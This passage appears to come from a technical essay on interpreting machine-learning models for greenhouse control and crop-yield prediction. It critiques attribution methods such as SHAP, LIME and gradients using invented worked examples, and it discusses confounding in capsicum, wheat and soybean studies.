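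With some models, the gradient can fail to predict the effect of even a small change in the input. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers functions that stay very close to a straight line but have tiny, steep ripples. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000T) to the invented model would change no prediction by more than 0.01, too little for a grower to notice, but it could change the slope by up to 10. The gradient at 0.9 could then be anywhere between −15 and 5, depending on where in a ripple the setpoint fell. Fitting a line over a wider range of setpoints, as LIME does, largely removes the effect of the ripples.

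### How simple does the model have to be?

The scores can still mislead when a model depends on only a few inputs, because this limits how many inputs matter but not how the prediction responds to each one. All three temperature curves would still score +8.55 if the models had no other inputs, and the counterexamples in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof can also depend on a single input.

Günther and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem in support of their own argument and ask what kind of simplicity would be enough. They start from a class of possible models, such as all those a given training procedure could produce. Learning the model's prediction for one input rules out every model that predicts something else for that input. An explanation may rule out more, but Günther and colleagues call it informative only if it leaves a less flexible set of models. They measure flexibility by how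 well the models in the set can fit random labels.

By this standard, an explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. If the class contains every differentiable function, learning the gradient at one point excludes all functions with a different gradient there. But for each excluded function, the class still contains one that has the right gradient and differs from it only in a tiny area around that point. The remaining functions can therefore fit other data just as well as the full class could.

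SHAP uses the model's outputs over a much wider range of inputs than a gradient does, but it fails the same test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the model's average output, a SHAP score depends only on outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the input being explained. For a grower with T = 0.9 and light at 1, these are settings with the same temperature, the same light, or some other value in common. A deep enough tree can produce the outputs needed for a given score on those settings and still predict anything for a sample of other settings.

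SHAP can fail even for additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. Günther and colleagues prove that an input's SHAP score for a single case is uninformative for these models if each curve can be a tree of unlimited depth. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) finds that SHAP scores do reflect how an additive model responds to changes in an input, but this finding concerns a plot of the input's scores for many cases.

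In the invented model, a plot of temperature's scores at many setpoints would match the temperature curve apart from a constant, so the grower would see the peak at 0.4. A single score gives only the curve's height at one setpoint. The rest of the curve could have any shape unless we know something about how sharply it can bend. Even the full plot would be ambiguous for light, because light interacts with CO2. With current settings of 0 as the baseline, light's score at full brightness ranges from 4.5 to 7.5, depending on the CO2 dosing. As a remedy, the paper proposes a card listing the valid interpretations, to accompany the scores.

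Limits on the model's shape can make explanations informative. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are informative if the model's slopes are limited in size and rate of change, and that SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. They acknowledge that their framework detects whether an explanation carries any information but doesn't measure how much. A limit that is enough for a proof may be too loose to make the explanation useful to a grower.

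If a grower only wants to know why the prediction at 0.9 is higher than the one at −1, it is reasonable to expect a local explanation to account for a single prediction and not reveal the rest of the model. But a grower who is about to change the setpoint needs to know how the model behaves at other inputs. Günther and colleagues argue that attribution methods examine the model at other inputs, so their results must have implications for those inputs if they mean anything.

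Suppliers could provide some of the missing information. Günther and colleagues suggest that an explanation could come with a guarantee of local stability, which limits how much the explanation can change within a given distance of the input. For temperature, the supplier might report a slope of −5 and guarantee that the slope changes by no more than 10 per unit. The grower could then work out that any reduction of less than one unit would raise the prediction. Without such a guarantee, or evidence that the model is simple, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations are suitable for auditing, regulation or other high-risk uses.

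### Running the model at other settings

Anyone who can run the yield model can test its response to a change more directly, by changing the input and reading the new prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach, arguing that once the user has stated the question precisely, repeated runs of the model can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

For a single input, the result is a response curve. *midr* (2025), which describes software for interpreting opaque models, defines the curve for input j as

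CPⱼ(t) = f(t, all other inputs at their actual values)

where t runs from the input's lowest value to its highest. CP stands for *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". If the grower's other four inputs are at their recommended values, the curve for temperature includes these points:

| Temperature setpoint | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 53.50 | 59.25 | 62.50 | 63.30 | 62.05 | 61.50 |

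The attribution score, 8.55, is the difference between the predictions at −1 and 0.9. The table also shows that the prediction peaks at 0.4 and falls on either side, which the score doesn't show. Covering the range in steps of 0.1 takes 21 runs, about as many as permutation sampling needs for a single random order of 20 inputs.

A response curve holds only for the values at which the analyst fixed the other inputs. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) calls computing such a curve the simplest experiment one can perform on a system, and points out that the curve fully describes a model with one input but becomes much less informative as the number of inputs grows. In the earlier example with the term 8LC, the curves for light and CO2 are both flat when the other input is 0, so a grower who saw only these two curves would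 conclude that neither input mattered.

Drawing the same curve for many cases, which is called an individual conditional expectation plot, can reveal such interactions. *midr* recommends it because curves with different shapes indicate that the input interacts with others. In the five-input model, raising light from −1 to 1 adds 6 units when CO2 dosing is at its lowest and 18 when it is at its highest. The temperature curves differ only in height. Subtracting each curve's value at a common starting point leaves only the differences in shape.

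To measure an interaction fully, the analyst has to vary the inputs together, and the cost rises quickly.

| Inputs varied together, 21 values each | Runs for one group | Runs for every such group among 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 21 | 420 |
| Two | 441 | 83,790 |
| Three | 9,261 | About 10.6 million |

Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten inputs that takes about 20,000 runs, and they acknowledge that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Running a small yield network 20,000 times is no obstacle, but it could be for a slow model or a supplier's service that charges for each prediction.

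Sparse dependence makes it practical to test combinations of inputs directly. If screening shows that only light, CO2 and temperature have much effect on the prediction, the analyst can try 21 values of each in every combination, which takes 9,261 runs. That is less than 1% of the runs needed for exact Shapley values with 20 inputs. The other inputs can stay as they are, except for linked readings such as drainage, which have to change with the settings, as in the earlier tests. The grower can then look up the prediction for any of these combinations in a table of the results.

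Such a table can miss a sharp dip or peak between two of its settings. In the invented model, the slope for temperature never exceeds 14 in either direction, so a prediction halfway between two setpoints 0.1 apart can differ from the prediction at either setpoint by at most 0.7 units. If a network's slopes have no known limit, the analyst can add more runs around the settings the grower is considering.

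## How is a recommended setting explained, as opposed to a predicted yield?

A table of predictions shows how the yield model responds to each setting, but a grower may also want to know why the software picked one setting from the table. The answer depends on costs and limits as well as on the model f, because the software reports the result of a search:

recommendation = the permitted setting x with the highest value of f(x) − cost(x)

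In the invented five-input model, costs are zero unless stated otherwise.

### Zero slope at the best temperature

At the recommended temperature of 0.4, the slope of predicted yield with respect to temperature is zero, so a gradient method assigns temperature no importance. But changing the temperature to −1 would lower predicted yield by 9.8 units.

The same is true of every input that a search sets inside its range. If a larger model had 20 inputs and its best setting put them all inside their ranges, the gradient would be a list of 20 zeros.

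Real searches stop slightly short of the peak, which can make the slopes misleading. If this one stopped at 0.399, temperature would have a slope of 0.01. A ranking of several such slopes would mostly reflect where the search happened to stop.

Light and CO2 have slopes of 9 and 7 because the search reached their limits while the prediction was still rising. These slopes are useful for estimating how much the prediction would rise if each limit were relaxed slightly, but they don't measure how much each input contributed to the gain.

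### Comparison with a named alternative

A contrastive explanation compares the recommendation with an alternative the grower names. This takes one extra run of the model for each alternative.

| Alternative, with the other inputs as recommended | Loss in predicted yield |
|---|---|
| Temperature at 0 (the current setpoint) | 0.8 |
| Temperature at −1 | 9.8 |
| Light at 0 | 9.0 |
| CO2 at 0 | 7.0 |
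| Light and CO2 at 0 | 13.0 |
| Humidity at −1 | 0.4 |

The answer for temperature depends on which alternative the grower names, but humidity hardly matters whatever the alternative. The search set humidity to its upper limit, but moving it to the lower limit would lower the predicted yield by only 0.4 units, so a grower with a good reason to keep the air drier can ignore that part of the recommendation.

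The analyst also has to decide whether the rest of the recommendation stays fixed when one setting changes. Suppose CO2 costs the equivalent of 5 units of yield per unit of C, and the software maximises yield minus this cost. It still recommends L = C = 1. If the grower keeps L at 0 but accepts everything else, yield minus cost falls by 9. Without the extra light, though, the added CO2 raises yield by less than it costs, so a new search with L fixed at 0 would lower C to −1 and reduce the loss to 7. The loss of 9 applies to a grower who overrides one setting by hand, and the loss of 7 to a grower who asks the software for a new plan.

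### Which settings were worth tuning?

Wever and colleagues make a similar distinction for the settings of learning algorithms. Their ablation analysis, the version of HyperSHAP that mixes default and tuned values, shows which of the chosen changes produced the gain. Their tunability analysis runs a separate search for each subset of settings:

v(S) = the best result available when the search may change only the settings in S

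They then calculate Shapley values from these results. At the CO2 price given above, and with all current settings at 0, the two analyses give different scores for the same 8-unit gain from light and CO2.

| Settings the search may change | Result with recommended values | Best result from a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Light only | 6 | 6 |
| CO2 only | −1 | 1 |
| Light and CO2 | 8 | 8 |
| Shapley value of light | 7.5 | 6.5 |
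| Shapley value of CO2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Raising CO2 without adding light wastes money, so CO2 gets a low ablation score. But a grower who could adjust only the CO2 would gain 1 unit by turning it down, and tunability includes this gain. Tunability scores are never negative, because a search with more settings to adjust can leave the extra ones unchanged.

Wever and colleagues prefer tunability to variance-based measures, which Sobol shares resemble, for deciding what to tune. In their example, two settings each add 1 to the result at their best value and nothing otherwise, but one has two possible values and the other has more. If the second has ten equally likely values, the variances are 0.25 and 0.09, although tuning either setting gains the same amount. If both settings are already at their best, the variances stay the same but the tunability scores drop to zero. These differences are a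 good reason to use tunability when a grower asks which controls deserve attention, although tunability requires a new search for every subset of settings.

### How exactly must the grower follow the recommendation?

When the slope is zero, curvature determines how much a small departure costs. For a smooth model, moving one input a small distance s from a peak inside its range loses about

½ × (size of the curvature) × s²

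The temperature curve has a curvature of −10, so the loss is 5s². A grower willing to lose 0.2 units can choose any setpoint between 0.2 and 0.6. Small changes in light lose more, because the loss is 9s, and a reduction of only 0.022 loses the same 0.2 units. A supplier could report these tolerances alongside each recommended value.

Tolerances for single inputs can be misleading when inputs compensate for each other. Suppose another model contains the term −5(P − V)², where P is the heating level and V is the vent opening. Changing either one alone by 0.2 from the best setting lowers the predicted yield by 0.2 units, but raising both by 0.2 leaves it unchanged. The analyst therefore also needs the curvature for pairs of inputs.

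Many neural networks consist of flat or sloping pieces joined at sharp edges, so software that calculates their curvature gets zero almost everywhere, even near a peak. The analyst can instead measure the tolerance by running the network at settings slightly above and below the recommended one.

### What a binding limit is worth

A limit is binding if removing it would let the search find a better setting. Optimisation software reports a multiplier for each limit, which is the rate at which the best result improves as the limit is relaxed. In the invented model, the multiplier for the light limit is 9, so raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 would add 0.9 units. The same change to the CO2 limit would add 0.7. Raising both would add 1.63, slightly more than the sum, because more of either increases the benefit of the other.

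The multiplier also depends on costs. If lamp light cost the equivalent of 5 units of yield per unit of L, the value of relaxing its limit would drop from 9 to 4. A grower could compare that figure with the price of more lamps, provided the network is reliable beyond the old limit, where it may have no training records.

The value the optimiser assigns to a limit can mislead when another limit restricts the same setting. Suppose the installed lamps and the electricity connection both prevent L from rising above 1. Upgrading only one would gain nothing, but the optimiser may assign the full 9 to the lamps, the full 9 to the connection, or any split between them. Rerunning the search with each limit relaxed separately, and then with both relaxed, would show that the grower has to upgrade both.

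### Settings chosen in order to learn

So far, the software has recommended the setting it expects to work best. Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems where every trial is expensive, sometimes recommends a setting because nobody knows how well it would work. The method fits a model that gives both an expected result m and an uncertainty s for each setting. For yield, a common rule is to try the setting with the highest value of

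score = m + λs

where λ controls how much the software values learning.

Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, apply Shapley values to this score instead of to the prediction. They call the method ShapleyBO. Because Shapley values are linear, each input's contribution splits exactly into two parts:

φⱼ(score) = φⱼ(m) + λ φⱼ(s)

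Suppose a greenhouse has tried many lamp settings but few humidity settings, and λ is 2. The invented contributions to one proposal might look like this:

| Input | Contribution to expected yield | Contribution to uncertainty | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | +3.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Humidity | +0.1 | +1.5 | 3.1 |

Humidity contributes most to the proposal, although the software predicts almost no yield from it. A grower who saw only the last column could easily conclude that humidity mattered most for a better harvest.

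Rodemann and colleagues checked the method on functions whose structure they knew. The first function had four parameters, each with a larger effect than the one before. With λ = 1, the contributions followed that order. With λ = 10, uncertainty was the main influence on the early proposals, and the four parameters contributed more equally. As the software learned, the expected result became the main influence.

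Another test added random noise that depended almost entirely on the first of two parameters, and the software avoided noisy settings. Over 30 runs, the first parameter contributed an average of 87 units through lower noise and 48 through a better expected result. The second contributed 158 through the expected result and almost nothing through noise. So an input can also drive a recommendation by making the outcome more predictable.

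The evidence for the collaboration in the paper's title comes from a simulation involving an exosuit, a wearable device that supports the back, with separate settings for assistance while lifting and while lowering. Fifteen people had compared pairs of settings in an earlier study, and the researchers used their answers to simulate each person's preferences. A second optimiser stood in for the human partner, starting with 90 data points while the main optimiser started with three.

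In the ShapleyBO team, the simulated partner checked how much each of the two settings contributed to the expected benefit of a proposal. If the ratio of these contributions differed from the partner's usual ratio by more than a factor of two, it substituted its own proposal. The researchers compared this team with the optimiser alone, the partner alone, a team that replaced every second proposal, and a team that applied the ratio rule to the settings themselves. They simulated 40 rounds of ten proposals for each person. The ShapleyBO team did best for all 15 people, and its advantage was statistically significant for ten.

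This is good evidence that the contributions can help identify proposals worth overruling, at least when the partner knows more than the optimiser. When the partner started with far less knowledge, every team did worse than the optimiser alone. The partner was simulated, so the experiment is not evidence that people would use the Shapley values as effectively.

### Controllers that plan ahead

Model predictive control repeats the search throughout the day. The controller predicts the greenhouse climate over the coming hours, finds the cheapest sequence of actions within the limits, and carries out only the first step. It then takes new measurements and plans again.

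Describing the controller's plan in words can help growers. *Automated analysis and textual summarization of time-varying references* (2025) presents software that finds the main turning points in the next day's planned temperature, humidity and CO2, then summarises them. The summary covers the plan but doesn't include the reasons for it.

*Enhancing greenhouse management with interpretable AI* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2025) presents an interface for asking why a controller recommended a setting. A grower types a question, and a language model answers it using retrieved information about the controller. According to *How we made greenhouse controllers explain themselves*, a blog post about the work, this information consists of the binding limits, their multipliers and the cost of each step. The system uses a diagram of physical relationships, such as the effect of vents on humidity, to rule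 out implausible explanations. The answer includes the underlying evidence so that the grower can check it.

This design suits the question well because the answer draws on the calculation that chose the action. The blog post also claims that the interface matches expert annotations far better than standard attribution methods do, but it gives no figures. The paper's abstract reports a 12.1% improvement over baseline methods in BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are, and doesn't mention attribution methods. Similar wording is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since an answer that named the wrong limit could still closely resemble the right one.

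A later paper does make the comparison. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, describe a method that checks possible reasons for an action in a fixed order:

1. The action keeps the greenhouse within a limit.
2. Most nearby alternatives are unworkable.
3. The action prevents a later violation.
4. The action saves more than 5% of the cost.
5. The action fits a pattern in past records.

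The first reason with enough evidence becomes the main explanation. To test a limit, the software removes it and solves the planning problem again. If the action changes and the new plan breaks the removed limit, the limit counts as a cause of the action. Solving the problem again is especially important in the greenhouse, where the preferred climate ranges are penalties in the objective and have no multipliers of their own.

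In one example, the controller set the heating to 70% although the greenhouse was at 21.9 °C. It had predicted that the temperature would fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30 without heating, and to 20.2 °C with it. For another cold morning, LIME attributed the heating to low current and outside temperatures. Both were low, but this explanation leaves out the forecast that made heating necessary.

The example also contains a mistake that a grower might not notice. The generated explanation calls 18 °C the hard safety limit, but the paper's description of the controller puts that limit at 14 °C. The 18 °C figure is the bottom of the preferred range, which the controller may leave at a penalty. A grower who wanted to save heat would need to know that the temperature can go below 18 °C.

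Naagarajan and colleagues scored explanations from 0 to 1 by comparing them with human-written references. In a simulated greenhouse with real weather, their method scored 0.478, a method based on the controller's sensitivity to changes scored 0.357, LIME 0.311 and SHAP 0.304. Their method had access to the controller's limits and could rerun its search, while LIME and SHAP assigned scores to current readings. The result is therefore better evidence for using the controller's calculations than for the claim that attribution would fail with the same information.

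A score of 0.478 is also too low for a grower to rely on the explanations. The paper reports that a few days of calibration raise the score to about 0.88, but the detailed results are for a building and a chemical plant, and they come from adjusting thresholds for multipliers, which the greenhouse version doesn't use for its preferred ranges. The paper also reports that the method can describe a preventive action as a reaction to current conditions, with this kind of error as high as 45% for the greenhouse. That is a serious weakness in a method designed to explain planning. Seven engineers, psychologists and mathematicians rated the explanations, but no growers did.

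### Policies with no search to inspect

Some controllers learn a policy, a function that turns current readings directly into actions. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy to earn more reward. The trained policy acts without searching through alternatives, so there may be no record of which options were rejected or which limits constrained the choice. The reward is usually a single number, and a high total could come from better growing conditions or from a shortcut that works only in the simulator.

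Bie, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, divide part of the reward into seven named components. Two concern temperature, and the others concern CO2, humidity, lamps, screens and how hard the equipment works. The CO2 component rewards dosing in daylight when the vents are mostly closed and CO2 is below 800 parts per million, and penalises dosing at night. During training, the original reward had a weight of 0.7 and the sum of the components 0.3.

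This change did not noticeably affect how much of the original reward the policies earned. Over three training runs each, tomato policies averaged 169.5 with the components and 168.8 without them. All of these policies beat the simulator's rule-based controller.

Bie and colleagues then fitted a small decision tree to each type of action to see whether a few readable rules could reproduce it. The table gives the share of each action's variation that its tree reproduced.

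| Action | Original reward | Reward with components |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 73% | 76% |
| CO2 dosing | 75% | 76% |
| Thermal screen | 65% | 84% |
| Vents | 66% | 69% |
| Lamps | 63% | 84% |
| Blackout screen | 59% | 75% |

The improvement for lamps and screens is substantial, but a readable rule may not be sensible. Wind speed was the most important reading in the lamp tree under both rewards, though it gives a grower no obvious reason to switch on the lamps. Wind speed may have varied with sunlight or the season in the simulated weather, in which case the tree could reproduce the lamp settings without showing a good reason for them.

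Another reason for caution is that the training method let the policy make only limited corrections to the existing rule-based controller's actions. Some of the structure in the trees may therefore come from rules people wrote rather than from anything the policy learned.

The improvement also disappeared when the researchers made the simulator more realistic, using climate records from the second Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, which also supplied the data for Bashir and colleagues' actuator study. On average, the error in simulated CO2 fell by 563 parts per million, mostly because of one team's greenhouse, where it fell by 1,759. In the other three it fell by between 63 and 113. Temperature predictions improved in two greenhouses and became slightly worse in two. In the adjusted simulator, the trees reproduced about 94% of the variation in the actions with either reward. An explanation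 of a learned policy can therefore depend on the simulator as much as on the reward.

The audit caught one serious error in comparing the simulator with real records. The simulator added up 96 scores a day, one every 15 minutes, while the greenhouse logs gave one score a day. This mismatch produced an apparent gap of about five units in the temperature score, and matching the time scales reduced it to at most 0.1. Without that check, a grower might have received an explanation for a difference caused only by the mismatch.

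### Explaining a copy of past control

The network of Bashir and colleagues predicts a class of greenhouse settings and needs yet another interpretation. Its records came from 28 sensors over six months of cherry tomato growing. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group the actuators into classes. The network is a transformer, which can weigh readings from different times.

The paper describes the control problem as minimising the actuators' energy use. But the network learned from labels based on past control, and the system's stated aim is to "replicate and enhance" past strategies. The network's 95% accuracy measures how well it reproduces those labels, and would be just as high if the past settings had wasted energy.

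Some of the most important inputs also appear to record the equipment's own state. A blackout-screen reading, a heating-pipe reading and the salt content of drain water had the highest scores on the network's built-in importance measure. SHAP ranked air temperature and total light highest, and the pipe reading was also among its leading inputs. In the LIME results, earlier blackout-screen readings largely determined the class that contains only the blackout curtain, and lamp readings favoured a class of lighting controls.

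Bashir and colleagues see the blackout result as confirmation that the setting is tied to the crop's need for darkness, but a simpler explanation is that a curtain that was closed five minutes ago is probably still closed. An analyst could test how much more the network learned by comparing it with a rule that repeats the previous setting, or by retraining it without readings of the equipment's state. Accuracy at the moments when the settings changed would be particularly informative, because a grower who asks why the curtain should close needs a reason that applies before it has closed.

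The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge provides stronger evidence than the copied decisions because the teams grew real crops. But the harvests are evidence about complete strategies, not single settings, and because each team had only one compartment, differences between compartments could also affect the ranking.

Harvest data can also be used to test reasons that sound sensible. Bie and colleagues used their reward components to score the teams' climate records, then compared the scores with the yield rankings. The correlation was 0.83 in the cucumber edition, though with only six teams a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. It was 0.20 for cherry tomatoes and 0.03 for dwarf tomatoes. The components encode familiar advice about temperature, light and CO2, but how closely teams followed that advice hardly predicted which of them harvested more tomatoes.

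## Does what drives the model also drive the crop?

A network that predicts yield learns from greenhouse records in which the grower or the controller changed the settings for a reason, often the weather. The weather also affects the crop, so attribution scores can be perfectly accurate about which inputs drove the network's prediction and still be wrong about which inputs affect the crop.

### Heating that seems to harm the crop

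Suppose yield in another invented greenhouse follows a simple formula:

yield = 50 + 6S + Q

S is sunlight and Q is heating, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Both help the crop, and the yield is 50 + 6S + Q. The controller heats more on dull days by setting Q = −S. Substituting −Q for S gives a yield of 50 − 6Q + Q, so the records fit the line 50 − 5Q exactly.

A network that receives only Q will learn this line. On the dullest day, when S = −1 and Q = 1, it correctly predicts 45, which is 5 units below the average, so heating scores −5. The score is faithful because the network does lower its prediction by 5 for every unit of heating. But in the greenhouse, each unit of heating adds 1 to the yield. Heating looks harmful because sunlight, a confounder, influences both the heating and the yield.

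Running the network at other settings doesn't expose the error. If the grower turns the heating down from 1 to −1 on the dullest day, the network predicts a rise from 45 to 55, but the yield would fall from 45 to 43. Testing the network on records left out of training doesn't expose the error either, because the same controller produced them. The error would show up in a greenhouse that heats by a different rule. With heating at 0 all season, for example, the network would predict 50 every day while the yield ranged from 44 to 56.

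Adding the sunlight readings as an input may not be enough to fix this. If Q = −S in every record, any formula 50 + aS + bQ with a − b = 5 fits perfectly. The true formula is one of these, but so is 50 + 2.5S − 2.5Q, in which heating still seems harmful. Training that penalises large weights favours this second formula.

The effect of heating becomes measurable when heating sometimes departs from the rule, for example because a boiler fails. Suppose there are 100 harvest records, and random variation gives each yield a standard deviation of 2. If the departures have a standard deviation of 0.1, a regression on S and Q estimates the effect of heating with a standard error of about 2. The true effect is 1, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. With departures of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.4. The departures must also be unrelated to the state of the crop. If a grower turns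 up the heating because the plants look ill, plant health becomes a new confounder.

### Inputs that never change

A controller that works very well can also make an important input look unimportant. In the five-input model, the best temperature is 0.4. If the controller holds the greenhouse there all season, temperature never differs from its average in the records, so temperature scores zero when that average is the baseline. Letting it fall to −1 would still reduce the yield by 9.8 units. Small fluctuations would barely change the score, since a temperature between 0.35 and 0.45 changes the yield by at most 0.0125 units.

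Heating may score zero as well, even though it changes every day. Suppose the indoor temperature is W + Q, where W is the warmth from outside and Q is the warmth from heating, and the controller sets Q = 0.4 − W. The indoor temperature stays at 0.4 and the yield doesn't vary with W or Q, so neither input helps a network predict the yield. Yet turning off the heating when W = −1 would lower the temperature to −1.

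An analyst can guard against this by reporting each input's range in the training records next to its score. If an input has a score of zero and a narrow range, the records can't show whether it matters. Choosing a baseline outside the range doesn't solve the problem, because the network had no training data there.

### Readings that respond to the crop

Some inputs, such as drainage, both affect the crop and depend on it. Suppose two crops each receive 10 litres of water. A vigorous crop takes up 7 litres and drains 3, while a weak one takes up 5 and drains 5. A network trained on such records would learn that low drainage predicts a high yield. A grower who then cut irrigation to reduce drainage wouldn't make the weak crop vigorous and might leave it short of water. Drainage also affects the crop, because too little of it lets salts build up around the roots. A single attribution score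 for drainage can't separate this effect from the crop's effect on drainage.

An input can get a large score without having any relationship with yield. Suppose a scale under the plants weighs both the plants (P) and the water around their roots (W), and a moisture sensor measures only the water. The scale reads M = P + W. If yield is 50 + 6P, a network can predict it perfectly by calculating 50 + 6M − 6W. When W is one unit above average, the moisture reading gets a score of −6. The −6W term only removes the water's weight from the scale reading, but a grower might conclude from the score that wet roots reduce the harvest.

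W is a suppressor variable, an input that improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another input. If P and W vary independently and in the same way, the scale alone accounts for half the variation in yield, and the two readings together account for all of it. Conditional Shapley values reduce the problem but don't remove it, since they give W a score of −1.5 for a crop with P = 0 and W = 1. A plot of yield against W alone would show no relationship, so an analyst who made one would have reason not to interpret the score as an effect on the crop.

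### How much evidence is in the capsicum records?

*Explainable Deep Learning for Greenhouse Horticulture* reports very accurate yield predictions. The researchers studied two capsicum cultivars, 'Gina' and 'YO8366', in one greenhouse compartment of about 420 square metres at Western Sydney University from January to June 2022. The details below come from the February 2026 preprint, and the journal *AgriEngineering* has since published a peer-reviewed version.

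The researchers trained four kinds of network. The 1D-CNN detects short patterns in time, the LSTM and BiLSTM are recurrent networks, and TinyTimeMixer is a compact forecasting model from IBM. The table gives R², the share of variation that each network's predictions reproduced.

| Network | 'Gina' yield | 'YO8366' yield | Daily energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D-CNN | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.179 |
| LSTM | 0.985 | 0.955 | 0.472 |
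| BiLSTM | 0.982 | 0.952 | 0.548 |
| TinyTimeMixer | 0.972 | 0.931 | 0.929 |

The networks were predicting the total harvest so far, which can only rise, so the yield results are less impressive than they look. Harvests took place twice a week from late April to late June, so there were about 18. Linear interpolation between them produced about 18,000 yield values at five-minute intervals, or roughly 1,000 for each weighing, but the added values contain no new information about the crop.

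Both cultivars grew in the same compartment under the same weather, which weakens the researchers' use of the similar rankings as evidence that their findings generalise across cultivars. If a spell of weather happened to coincide with good harvests, it would mislead both sets of networks in the same way. With about 18 harvest periods and 20 inputs, even a linear formula could fit every harvest exactly using inputs that had nothing to do with yield.

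The date alone might predict the running total almost as well as the networks did. Suppose 18 harvests vary at random, with a standard deviation of half their average weight, and the weather has no influence on them. A straight line through the running total would still have an average R² of about 0.99. This calculation uses invented harvests, so it doesn't prove that the capsicum networks learned only the season. But the preprint compares the networks only with one another, not with a model that uses only the date. It also doesn't describe how the researchers separated training data from test data. If they split the five-minute steps at random, most test steps would lie on the same straight line as the training steps just before and after them.

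The results for energy use fit this suspicion. Daily energy use doesn't accumulate over the season, and three of the four networks predicted it much less well. This is only weak evidence, because energy use may be harder to predict for other reasons.

### What the capsicum networks could not see

The preprint classifies twelve inputs as controlled, including CO2 concentration and vent temperature. Its list of inputs has no indoor CO2 reading or indoor temperature.

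| Kind of input | Number |
|---|---|
| Irrigation, drainage and water uptake | 10 |
| Position of a vent or curtain | 1 |
| Energy supplied through the heating water | 1 |
| Outside weather, including outside CO2 | 8 |

Indoor temperature and CO2 were not among the inputs, so the ranking can't show that they matter less than sunlight or drainage. Half the inputs concern water, and one directly measures how much the plants took up. A larger crop usually takes up more water, so that measurement partly reflects growth that has already happened.

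How the researchers chose inputs may have contributed to the gaps. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A constant temperature has no mutual information with yield, however important it is to the plants, so this method tends to discard inputs that a controller holds steady. It also keeps confounded inputs, because they help predict yield.

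The controller makes the problem worse because it switched the heating and cooling according to the indoor air temperature, relative humidity and dryness of the air, none of which the networks received. Their inputs included a record of the heating but not the conditions that triggered it, much like the invented network that received only Q.

The season could also distort the score for solar radiation. In Sydney, the days grow shorter from late April to late June while the total harvest rises, so a network could use falling radiation as a sign that the season was further along. Radiation would then have a high score, but lower radiation would raise the predicted harvest, which is the opposite of its effect on growth. The preprint connects radiation's importance with photosynthesis, but its text doesn't report whether higher radiation raised or lowered the predictions. Checking this would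 be an easy first test of the connection with photosynthesis.

Outside CO2 was one of the main predictors in the energy models, which raises a similar doubt. It seems more likely to be a proxy, an input that predicts well because it varies with something else, than a cause of energy use. CO2 near the ground tends to build up on still nights, when a greenhouse may also need heat. The researchers, however, call the relationship physically intuitive because CO2 influences ventilation.

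### Comparing the SHAP and attention rankings

The researchers used Gradient SHAP to score the inputs of all four networks. They also trained a fifth network with attention, a mechanism that weights some inputs and times more heavily than others. For yield, the input rankings from Gradient SHAP and attention overlap only partly.

| Input | Gradient SHAP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Among the most important | Moderate |
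| Drainage | Important but secondary | Among the highest |
| Total irrigation consumption | Near zero in several networks | Among the highest |

In the preprint, the researchers describe the two methods as strongly consistent and attribute the differences to timing and to correlations between inputs. The methods may also differ because the attention weights come from a different network, whose accuracy the researchers did not report.

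Attention was highest near the start of the input window and again in its later part. The researchers suggest these periods may reflect stages of growth or recent responses to irrigation. The yield data can't show how the crop responds within a few days, because they were constructed so that yield rises at a constant rate between harvests.

The preprint warns that the attention patterns over time "reflect learned associations rather than causal relationships" and calls for agronomic experiments to test any causal interpretation. The same caution applies to the SHAP scores, and it is hard to reconcile with the preprint's description of radiation and drainage as the primary drivers of yield, or with its claim to offer practical guidance on irrigation. A safer conclusion is that these inputs helped several networks reproduce one compartment's harvest total over about nine weeks.

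### Field crops, where nobody sets the weather

Outdoor studies avoid part of the controller problem because no one adjusts the weather in response to the crop, though farmers may still irrigate in response to dry weather. Records from many places and years also provide more independent evidence than one greenhouse season, but place and time can be confounders.

Wolanin, Mateo-García and colleagues studied wheat in 143 Indian districts over 13 years in *Estimating and understanding crop yields with explainable deep learning* (2020). A network that received only day length predicted yield very well, although day length carries no information about the condition of the crop. The researchers suggest that the network was using day length to recognise the district, since both day length and yield vary with latitude. An attribution method would correctly attribute the network's predictions entirely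 to day length, but this would not show that day length drove the yield.

They also tested how well location alone predicts yield, by averaging each district's yields from the other years. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this average scored 0.812, better than any network without district information. The best network, which used district information, scored 0.868. In 2012, a year of unusually high yields, the average scored only 0.288, and the networks did much better. The satellite and weather data were therefore most useful in the unusual year, which the overall scores do not show.

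In another test, Wolanin and colleagues removed a warm spell around day 100 of the season from one district's temperature record, and the predicted yield rose. They present this as support for the claim that higher minimum temperatures reduce yield. The test is good evidence of how the network responds to temperature, but no wheat grew under the edited temperatures. Warm nights may also coincide with cloud or humidity, which could have harmed the crop instead.

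Time has a similar role in *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting*, the Brazilian soybean study. The crop year received about three-quarters of the total SHAP importance, with an average absolute score of 760 kilograms per hectare, compared with 197 for weather. A farmer can't choose the crop year, which only stands in for technology and management.

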